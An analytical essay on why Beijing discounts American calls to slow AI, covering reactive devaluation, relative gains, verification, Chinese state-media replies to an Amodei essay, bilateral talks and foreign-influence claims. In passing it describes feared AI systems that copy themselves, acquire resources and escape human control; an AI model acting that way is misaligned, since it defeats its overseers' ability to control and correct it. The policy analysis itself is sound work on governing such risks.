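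If Beijing judges a signal by what the sender gives up, an open letter from American scientists is a weak one, because they sacrifice so little by signing it. An American laboratory that delayed a profitable model would send a stronger signal, although Beijing might suspect that the model did not work. Washington could send an even stronger signal by relaxing its export controls as part of a slowdown, since it would be giving up an advantage it values.

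Some advocates, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, combine warnings about AI risk with support for export controls. This invites the charge that their safety proposals are really meant to hold back a rival's development. Amodei may be sincere, since someone who fears both runaway AI and its misuse by an authoritarian government could consistently want both safety measures and export controls. But an American using safety as a pretext to hold China back would recommend the same policies, so a Chinese reader cannot judge Amodei's sincerity from them.

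The official can also ask a trusted Chinese scientist. If that scientist is as reliable as the sincere foreign expert and independently gives the same warning, the official's belief rises from 0.34 to 0.70. Meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety may therefore have more effect through the Chinese scientists they convince than through their joint statements. The effect will be smaller if the official thinks the scientist is only repeating what foreigners said.

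The assumption that 80% of the experts are self-interested is arbitrary, but governments have used the language of shared danger to their own advantage before. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) argues that the United States did so with "strategic stability" in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s and early 1990s. The term traditionally meant that neither superpower had a reason to strike first, but in Cameron's account the Reagan and Bush administrations redefined it to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. Cameron sees the START I treaty of 1991 as a victory for the American definition over the Soviet one.

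A Chinese official who knows this history could reasonably ask whether Americans might use "AI safety" in a similar way. But START I also required both countries to cut their arsenals, so a proposal can favour the side that proposes it and still reduce a danger to everyone.

### What experiments show about a proposal's source

The official in the illustration calmly estimates how many experts are self-interested, but psychologists have found that people also rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it, an effect known as reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger introduced the idea in 1988, and Ross later wrote a book chapter on it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

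In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the experimenters attributed it to different people. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% of respondents said that it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev. Distrust of the adversary therefore had a much larger effect than trust in the president, since support was 36 percentage points lower for Gorbachev than for the analysts but only ten points higher for Reagan.

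The plan really was Gorbachev's, and his motives were mixed. He approved it in late December 1985 and announced it in January 1986. He thought Reagan, who wanted a world without nuclear weapons, might accept it, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. Two senior Soviet officials had drafted the plan, and by adopting it Gorbachev also "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts, in the words of Andrei Grachev, later his spokesman. Pedestrians could not have known this and had no time to check the text for hidden disadvantages, so it was reasonable for them to treat the author's name as a clue to whom the plan favoured. But deep reductions in both countries' arsenals followed (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*), so those who dismissed the plan as propaganda were mistaken.

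*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of the effect in a continuing conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians. In the second, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had proposed it.

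Political views also mattered in the second study. Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. People may therefore discount a proposal from their own government if a party they oppose is in power. If American advocates win over one party, the other could discount their proposals for the same reason.

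The third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently when they come from an adversary. AI proposals are easy to interpret in different ways. A reader who trusts whoever proposes a "pause" may assume it would apply equally to everyone, while a suspicious reader looks for the exception that lets the proposer's own laboratories continue. The vague wording that helps an open letter attract signatures may therefore make it less persuasive to a rival.

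An adversary's approval can also reduce support for a proposal. In an experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a compromise Israel had offered. They rated the compromise more highly if the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than if it said they had accepted it. If Americans react the same way, Chinese praise for a safety bill could lose it votes in Congress.

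People can come to value a proposal less even when it doesn't come from an enemy. When Stanford University was deciding whether to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa, students rated possible plans more highly while they were hypothetical than after the university had made its choice. This is a reason to discuss limits on AI in Track 2 meetings first, where participants can improve an idea before anyone has to accept or reject it as a rival's offer.

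None of these experiments tested officials. Officials have staff who can study a full text, and they can ask for changes, while a pedestrian has to judge from a short description. Reagan's administration considered whether Gorbachev's plan was just propaganda, but answered with a detailed counter-proposal to find out whether he was serious. But officials may also have distrusted the rival for their whole careers and may fear seeming gullible. The experiments also measured opinions of a proposal, and a government may sign an agreement it dislikes because having none would be worse.

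The findings are a more reliable guide to voters than to officials, though voters' opinions limit what officials can accept. To learn about officials, researchers could show policy advisers in Beijing and Washington the same AI testing plan, attributed to different countries, including a neutral one such as Singapore.

Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, drew on their work with people on both sides of the conflicts in Northern Ireland and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. They found that a weaker party often responds coolly to concessions from a stronger one, even when it would benefit, because accepting can feel humiliating. They also thought it futile to explain why one's own side is right without addressing the other side's fears about the future. If this applies to AI, further warnings about loss of control may do less to persuade Chinese officials than a credible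 account of where a slowdown would leave China.

### Fear of falling behind and fear of being cheated

Officials who believe that a danger is real still have to decide whether a proposed limit is worth its cost. A simple condition for accepting it is:

reduction in risk × loss avoided > position given up + (chance of undetected cheating × damage from cheating)

To illustrate the condition, again with invented numbers, suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, and the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. The country would give up 20 units of position. There is also a 50% chance that the rival would cheat undetected and do 100 units of damage, which is an expected loss of 50. The total expected loss of 70 exceeds the benefit, so the country refuses.

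If inspections cut the chance of undetected cheating to 10%, the expected damage falls to 10 and the total loss to 30, so the country accepts. But inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets. If that raised the value of the position given up from 20 to 45, the total loss would be 55 and the country would refuse again, even though cheating had become much harder. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that so few arms-control agreements exist because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to make a state less secure.

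Doubt about a rival's motive reduces the benefit an official expects from a limit on AI. An official who thinks there is a 34% chance that the danger is real expects about half as much benefit as one who thinks the chance is 66%. Estimates of the possible harm matter even more. People who expect human extinction, as Barnett and Scher do, will accept almost any loss of position to prevent it, while an official who expects a series of serious but limited accidents will not. Many disputes about AI treaties are therefore disputes about how bad the outcome could be.

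Position matters because states care about relative gains, what they win or lose compared with a rival, as well as what they win or lose in themselves. Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the value the state places on the agreement. Suppose an agreement would bring China 10 units and the United States 16. If k is 0.5, China values it at 7 and accepts. If k is 2, China values it at −2 and refuses, although the agreement would make it better off.

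Robert Powell explained in 1991 that relative gains matter most when a state could use an advantage to attack successfully without losing too much itself. The United States and China can trade soybeans without worrying much about who gains more, but frontier AI has military uses, so their concern about relative gains is likely to be high. The Soviet Union had a similar objection in 1946 to the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

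Which country gains from a slowdown depends on what the slowdown limits. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first. If only American models had reached it, Chinese laboratories could catch up while American ones waited. Equal percentage cuts in the computing power used for training would leave the United States ahead. Campaigners can call both measures a slowdown, but Washington has more reason to resist the ceiling, and Beijing the cuts.

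Governments can also start with work that gives a rival little advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of technical work by whether cooperation could make AI more capable in general, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Possible joint work | Main dangers |
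|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the computers for harmful work or tampers with them |
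| Evaluation | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Methods that bring out a model's best performance also help a rival improve its own models |

Verification methods and protocols might be the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made, so it need not reveal much that is new. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. Rivals could guard against hidden flaws in verification software by developing it in the open and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

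Bucknall and colleagues also describe a case in which the leading state gave a safety technology to its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Sharing the design benefited Americans because an accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The United States gave up almost none of its advantage, and because it asked for no promise in return, the Soviet Union had no commitment to break. A method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying themselves could perhaps be shared in the same way, as long as it did not also make the systems more useful.

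The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement. None of them listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and one of the two lead authors works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings. Chinese experts might worry more that inspectors could report back to the agencies that enforce American export controls. Designing an inspection method together is also much easier than admitting inspectors to a laboratory.

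But joint work on verification could help show which fear matters more. If governments mainly fear cheating, better verification methods should make them more willing to accept limits. If they mainly fear losing position, they may welcome the research and still refuse the limits.

### What leaders gain from defiance

Rejecting foreign advice can also be popular. The political scientist Rochelle Terman noticed this while working for a human rights group focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, where public criticism often did more harm than good, according to UChicago News' *When does shaming work*. Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) uses data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to explain when such criticism improves a government's conduct and when it provokes a backlash.

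Clark (2024), in the review *The geopolitics of shaming*, describes the argument that the effect of criticism depends on existing relations between the two states. A rival loses little by criticising and may gain from damaging the target's reputation. People in the target country can easily see the criticism as an attack, which lets their leaders win support by standing up to it. A friendly state risks a valuable relationship by criticising, so its criticism is rarer and more credible.

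According to *Beyond the Backlash* (Cronin-Furman, 2025), the book's central claim is that shaming may have little to do with wanting improvement. If that is right, defiance is partly a response to the critic's motives, and the two are hard to separate in practice. The clearest sign of defiance would be a leader who privately accepts the criticism but still attacks it in public.

In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Terman and Erik Voeten tested part of the argument on the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations about one another's human rights records. They found that states were gentler with their strategic partners, but were more likely to accept recommendations from them. For AI-risk advocates, this suggests that Beijing may be more likely to accept a request from a government on good terms with China, and that a European ally may have more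 influence in Washington than a Chinese official.

In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones examines how the Chinese public reacts to foreign criticism of China's human rights record. In survey experiments, he told some Chinese respondents about such criticism and varied its source. Criticism from the United States could make people more satisfied with China's human rights record, while criticism from a source that was not a rival was less likely to do so. He also found that Chinese state media sometimes publicise American criticism they could censor, which makes sense if the criticism strengthens support for the party. However, respondents in an authoritarian country may hide their real opinions, and the experiments tested the public rather than officials.

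AI warnings may provoke less defiance than human rights criticism because campaigners can make them without accusing anyone. A Chinese leader can agree that AI systems might escape control without admitting to any wrongdoing. Campaigners lose this advantage when they describe Chinese laboratories as uniquely reckless. Defiance also brings rewards in Washington, where Trump can oppose "globalist regulation" with little political damage, and Chinese support for a UN body makes that easier.

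Foreign pressure sometimes works between rivals. In 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hackers' theft of trade secrets, and Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington. During the state visit, both presidents promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets online to benefit their companies. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Xi wanted to avoid sanctions and have a successful visit, much as Argentina's junta wanted American export credit in 1978. Because the promise was mutual, he could accept it without appearing to give in.

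Pressure on the United States in the 1980s came from protesters at home and in allied countries. Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the Reagan administration adapted its arms-control policy to the antinuclear mood, even while it fought the nuclear freeze campaign in Congress. In November 1981 Reagan announced the "zero option", a proposal to negotiate removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In October 1983, amid large protests against new American missiles, he suggested to his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

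Soviet leaders reacted very differently to pressure from their rival. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, when the American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983, the Kremlin broke off arms-control negotiations and resumed deploying its own SS-20 missiles. About a year later, it planned a 45% increase in military spending. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had concluded that nobody could get peace from "the imperialists" by begging for it.

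The American protesters could vote against Reagan, and the Europeans could make it harder for their governments to accept his missiles. Foreign AI-risk advocates have no such power over Chinese leaders and no sanctions to threaten. But if Chinese scientists or companies themselves propose the measures these advocates want, Beijing can adopt them without seeming to follow American advice.

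## How China has answered calls to slow or limit AI

In September 2026, Chinese state newspapers dismissed a prominent American plea to slow AI as a plot against China. At about the same time, Chinese regulators were warning about loss of control of AI, and before the month ended a vice premier had discussed AI with the US Treasury secretary. Taken together, these responses suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously but would not necessarily welcome a slowdown.

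### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies to slow how fast their models advance, to leave more time to manage the dangers. He wanted to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinate the pace across the industry, and eventually cooperate with other countries. In the same essay he urged Washington not to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the slowdown. On Sunday Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

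The chip controls were a partial answer to that dilemma, because American companies can slow down more safely if their rivals are further behind. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his worry about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed". But Washington could adopt the controls and ignore the slowdown, which would leave China worse off and the danger of runaway AI in the United States as great as before.

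By Monday 14 September the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, had responded with an editorial. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei's true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial did not deny that AI could escape control, but argued that excluding China from AI innovation would make this more likely. A publication outside China had already used the "Cold War playbook" phrase in June, when The Decoder headlined an article about another of his essays *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

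The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks the Global Times quoted, he mentioned neither Amodei nor chips. "Fear-mongering" could refer to warnings about human extinction or to warnings about China.

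Stan also reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Its report cited the Global Times, but Reuters attributed a very similar charge of "monopolistic hegemony" to the newspaper's own editorial and mentioned no ministry. Without a ministry transcript, the remark is best treated as unconfirmed. The attribution matters because a ministry's statement commits the government in a way that a tabloid's does not.

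China Daily, the party's main English-language newspaper, accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance in AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. In the long passages that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily infers these motives from who would benefit, which is weak evidence of a plot, especially among three fierce competitors. Its objection to the proposal itself was stronger: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." It also urged China and the United States to cooperate wherever neither could manage the consequences alone, and pointed to their planned talks.

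On 14 September the Global Times also quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, who said Amodei advocated restrictions to hold China back while accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Both positions appear in Amodei's essay, so the objection does not depend on a guess about his motives. Another expert quoted by the paper, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

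Two days later, Qi (2026) quoted three more commentators in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. By then President Trump had dismissed a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had ruled out a moratorium. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought the companies and the politicians wanted the same thing, and that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, said Americans expect other countries to do to them what they would do to others.

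Ma's prediction is the easiest of these claims to test. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public to stop hackers exploiting it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, so a company will sometimes give up sales for safety. But Anthropic only delayed a release, which is easier than slowing its research. The three experts are also unrepresentative. They work on telecoms and trade, and the newspaper that chose them had already condemned the essay. The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements on loss of control might have answered differently.

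### What Chinese regulators were doing

On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. According to Tom's Hardware, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and its standards agency have said that AI development needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control.

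These warnings build on the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, first issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. That version already described AI systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles and added a method for grading risks, which industry regulators are supposed to adapt. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the 2025 framework was not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. TC260 had issued version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington.

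The first two frameworks asked developers to test and monitor their systems and to be able to intervene. Neither limited how capable a model could become. Chinese policy therefore overlaps with some of the weaker demands of AI-risk advocates, such as testing, but not with their calls for a slowdown.

Xi sent a similarly mixed message on 17 July, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The day before, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. Its safeguards later failed to prevent offensive hacking in the British and American tests.

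China has practical reasons to encourage open models despite this danger. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the policy as a response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States, though CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design their products around. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on three tiers: free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and a ban on sending the most sensitive ones abroad.

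Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Chinese AI companies about restricting or licensing exports of their models, possibly open ones as well as closed. The officials also considered making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese model technology, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Trivium China, a consultancy, named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as the companies the commerce ministry had reportedly consulted. New export controls followed in October, but Concordia AI's analysts concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

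The United States had acted first, with controls in June that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. The US and Chinese governments have both begun to restrict who can obtain their countries' strongest models, without any agreement between them. This could keep some dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. But export controls do not slow domestic laboratories, and a government may want them mainly to protect its companies' secrets.

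### What China proposes instead

Chinese diplomats usually respond to calls for limits with proposals for cooperation and wider access to AI.

| Proposal | What it offers | What China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Principles, including an equal right for every country to develop AI, tests graded by risk, and opposition to technological barriers | A principle to cite against US chip controls, with no new limits on its own developers |
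| World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (proposed July 2025) | An international body, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, to share technology and coordinate rules | Influence over the agenda, and closer ties with countries that may buy Chinese technology |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance (created August 2025) | Assessments by 40 experts and an annual meeting open to all members | A forum where the United States has one voice among 193 and where military AI is off the agenda |

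Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Officials had surely prepared the text earlier, but the timing made it easy to read the passage against technological barriers as a response to those controls. The Foreign Ministry was still making the same case in June 2026, when its spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

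WAICO is more ambitious because China would host it and could shape it from the start. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference, and months later AI Safety in China still found few details. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" at the 2026 conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, open models support China's bid to set rules. A ministry that already uses a Chinese model has a practical reason to join an organisation that offers training and technical help with that model.

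Supporting the UN route requires little of China as long as the United States opposes it. The General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. China could side with the majority without accepting any inspection, because neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can impose anything. The panel does carry some risk for Beijing, because if its scientists concluded that frontier development should slow, Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss them as a tool of American companies.

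Many developing countries prefer these proposals because other forums have left them out. A UN advisory body found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Governments with few computers and engineers also tend to care more about missing the benefits of AI than about slowing it down. China addressed that concern in a 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which the Assembly adopted without a vote and with American support.

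Open models also appeal because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it, whereas Washington showed in June that it could cut foreigners off from an American model overnight. This advantage will shrink if China starts to keep its best models at home. Countries that prefer Chinese technology may still disagree with Beijing. South Africa endorsed the September call by Finland and Norway for mandatory testing of frontier models, but China did not sign it.

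### Talks between the two governments

Beijing was slow to discuss AI with Washington. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials would meet on the subject, but the meeting took another six months to arrange. In early May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China did not do so at the time.

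The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the Biden-era talks mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. This is an American judgement of China's motives, and Beijing might also have sent diplomats because it expected to hear accusations.

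In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check compliance, and neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement and describes the two years after the talks as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

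The freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue, but did not say what it would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda, saying both countries should "check brakes before setting off".

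Chinese scholars were more specific. Xiao Qian, who later criticised Amodei's position in the Global Times, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and to work out in detail how humans would keep control. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured sharing incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had defined. According to the newsletter, these opinions are not official policy, though they help shape the debate. The September summit produced an incident channel like the one Xiao had proposed.

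Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue in New York in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to the financial outlet Wall Street News. The expert in Axios had said that the presence of Chinese technical experts would show whether Beijing was serious. Both men have far more authority than the delegates in Geneva had, but they are economic officials, so whether the talks met the expert's test depends on who accompanied them.

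Trump and Xi announced the regular dialogue and the incident channel at their summit later that week. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still said "AI". This small discrepancy is a reason for caution about agreements that only one government has described, such as the understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. The details of that understanding come from Bessent. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

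The next exchange was due by November according to the White House, and in November according to China's State Council. The two sides later set it for 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

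### Whether Beijing rejects the risk, the messenger or the terms

Chinese regulators have warned of loss of control since 2024, and even the Global Times editorial treated it as a real possibility, so Beijing is unlikely to reject the risk altogether. It is more plausible that Chinese leaders accept the danger but consider it too remote or too uncertain to justify slowing down. Xi's support for open models fits this explanation, since he would probably not encourage companies to publish their next model if he expected it to escape control. The lack of any known Chinese limit on AI capability also fits, although the American government has not set one either.

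More evidence suggests that Beijing distrusts those who call for limits on AI. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether the Communist Party could close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Scholars at Fudan University noted that on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published another report on the importance of chips and on loopholes in the controls. Chinese officials could therefore see from Anthropic's own statements that it wanted to hold China back in AI.

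Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", seems at first to count against this explanation, because it too supported chip controls, yet Chinese commercial media mostly covered it neutrally or even warmly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agreed with Amodei about the controls but thought such an adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. If the messenger alone had caused the hostility in September, the January essay should have met the same hostility.

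But the two cases differ in publisher as well as date. Some of the commercial outlets had cut the hostile passages, while the September attacks came from state newspapers. The comparison shows that Chinese readers can take an interest in a warning from an American who favours chip controls, but not that the government changed its mind about him. A better test would compare what the same outlets published about both essays.

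The circumstances had also changed. In September, less than two weeks before a summit, the heads of three leading American AI companies supported a slowdown. State newspapers had more reason to attack a proposal that might become policy, and they could also use the attacks to tell Washington in advance which terms China would refuse.

This fits the third explanation, that Beijing is bargaining. In Geneva in 2024, its officials complained about American restrictions, and the AI dialogue is now part of trade talks, where they can also raise chips and tariffs. China also has leverage because it controls exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. After Washington restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres on 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump with a hug two days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces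 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China badly needs to stop the spiral of new controls.

China has made no known offer to slow its laboratories in return for chips, which weakens the bargaining explanation. It may never have had a reason to make one. Amodei could not offer to relax the chip controls and did not want to, and Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. By late November Washington had restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked, but had not adopted the slowdown. Nothing suggests that his essay caused the new rules, but from Beijing the result looked much like what the Global Times had warned of.

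American experts disagree about what to do next. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. The controls do hurt Chinese AI research. A Lawfare article that drew on meetings with AI researchers in China reports that almost all of them complained of too little computing power. But pressure can win a concession only if Beijing believes that Washington would relax the controls in return, and many American supporters of the controls want to keep them whatever China does about safety.

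The November summit was a limited test of McGuire's approach. Xi still supported cooperation on AI safety three days after the new restrictions, so the chip dispute had not ended the talks. But the presidents did not announce any limit that would weaken either country's position in AI. A private American offer to ease some controls in exchange for a verified slowdown would be a much more informative test. If Beijing refused even to discuss such an offer, the bargaining explanation would look much weaker.

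## Claims of foreign influence behind AI-risk advocacy in the United States

Chinese state newspapers accuse American AI-risk advocates of trying to hold China back, while some American politicians and industry groups accuse them of helping China. Chinese operators have tried to influence American opinion on AI, but the posts investigators traced to them were mostly about electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. The American accusers have not shown that Chinese money paid for warnings about loss of control over AI, or that Chinese instructions prompted them.

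### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers came from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also spoke. Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* describes a discussion of extinction, unemployment and an AI treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. Xue called the AI race between the United States and China "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety.

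Critics mostly attacked the guest list. Domino Theory reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Less than five months later, Bessent himself discussed AI with a Chinese vice premier, though as a negotiator for the US government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded lobby group, said Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. He said Sanders was "walking right into it".

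A month before the panel, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The bill gave his critics a reason to connect the panel with data centres, although the panel was not about them.

The most detailed accusation comes from Sam Lyman in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026), which calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". Lyman points out that Xue is a counsellor of China's cabinet, the State Council, and chairs an expert committee under the science ministry. Both Chinese speakers have appeared many times in state media. These facts are a good reason not to treat Xue as independent of Beijing.

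They do not show that Beijing arranged the panel, and Lyman does not explain how Sanders chose his speakers. Masley notes that the party owns or supervises all major Chinese media, so any prominent Chinese academic will appear in them. Xue and Zeng are also among the Chinese AI-risk experts best known abroad, and both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as had Tegmark. Sanders's bill is harder still to reconcile with a Chinese plot, because it would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which Masley expects would include China.

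### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

The Bitcoin Policy Institute is a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry's interests and also campaigns for American leadership in computing. Lyman, its head of research, used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter, and before that worked for Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. He therefore has reasons to favour data centres, but much of his evidence comes from tax filings and published articles that anyone can check. He also accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, electricity prices and the power grid.

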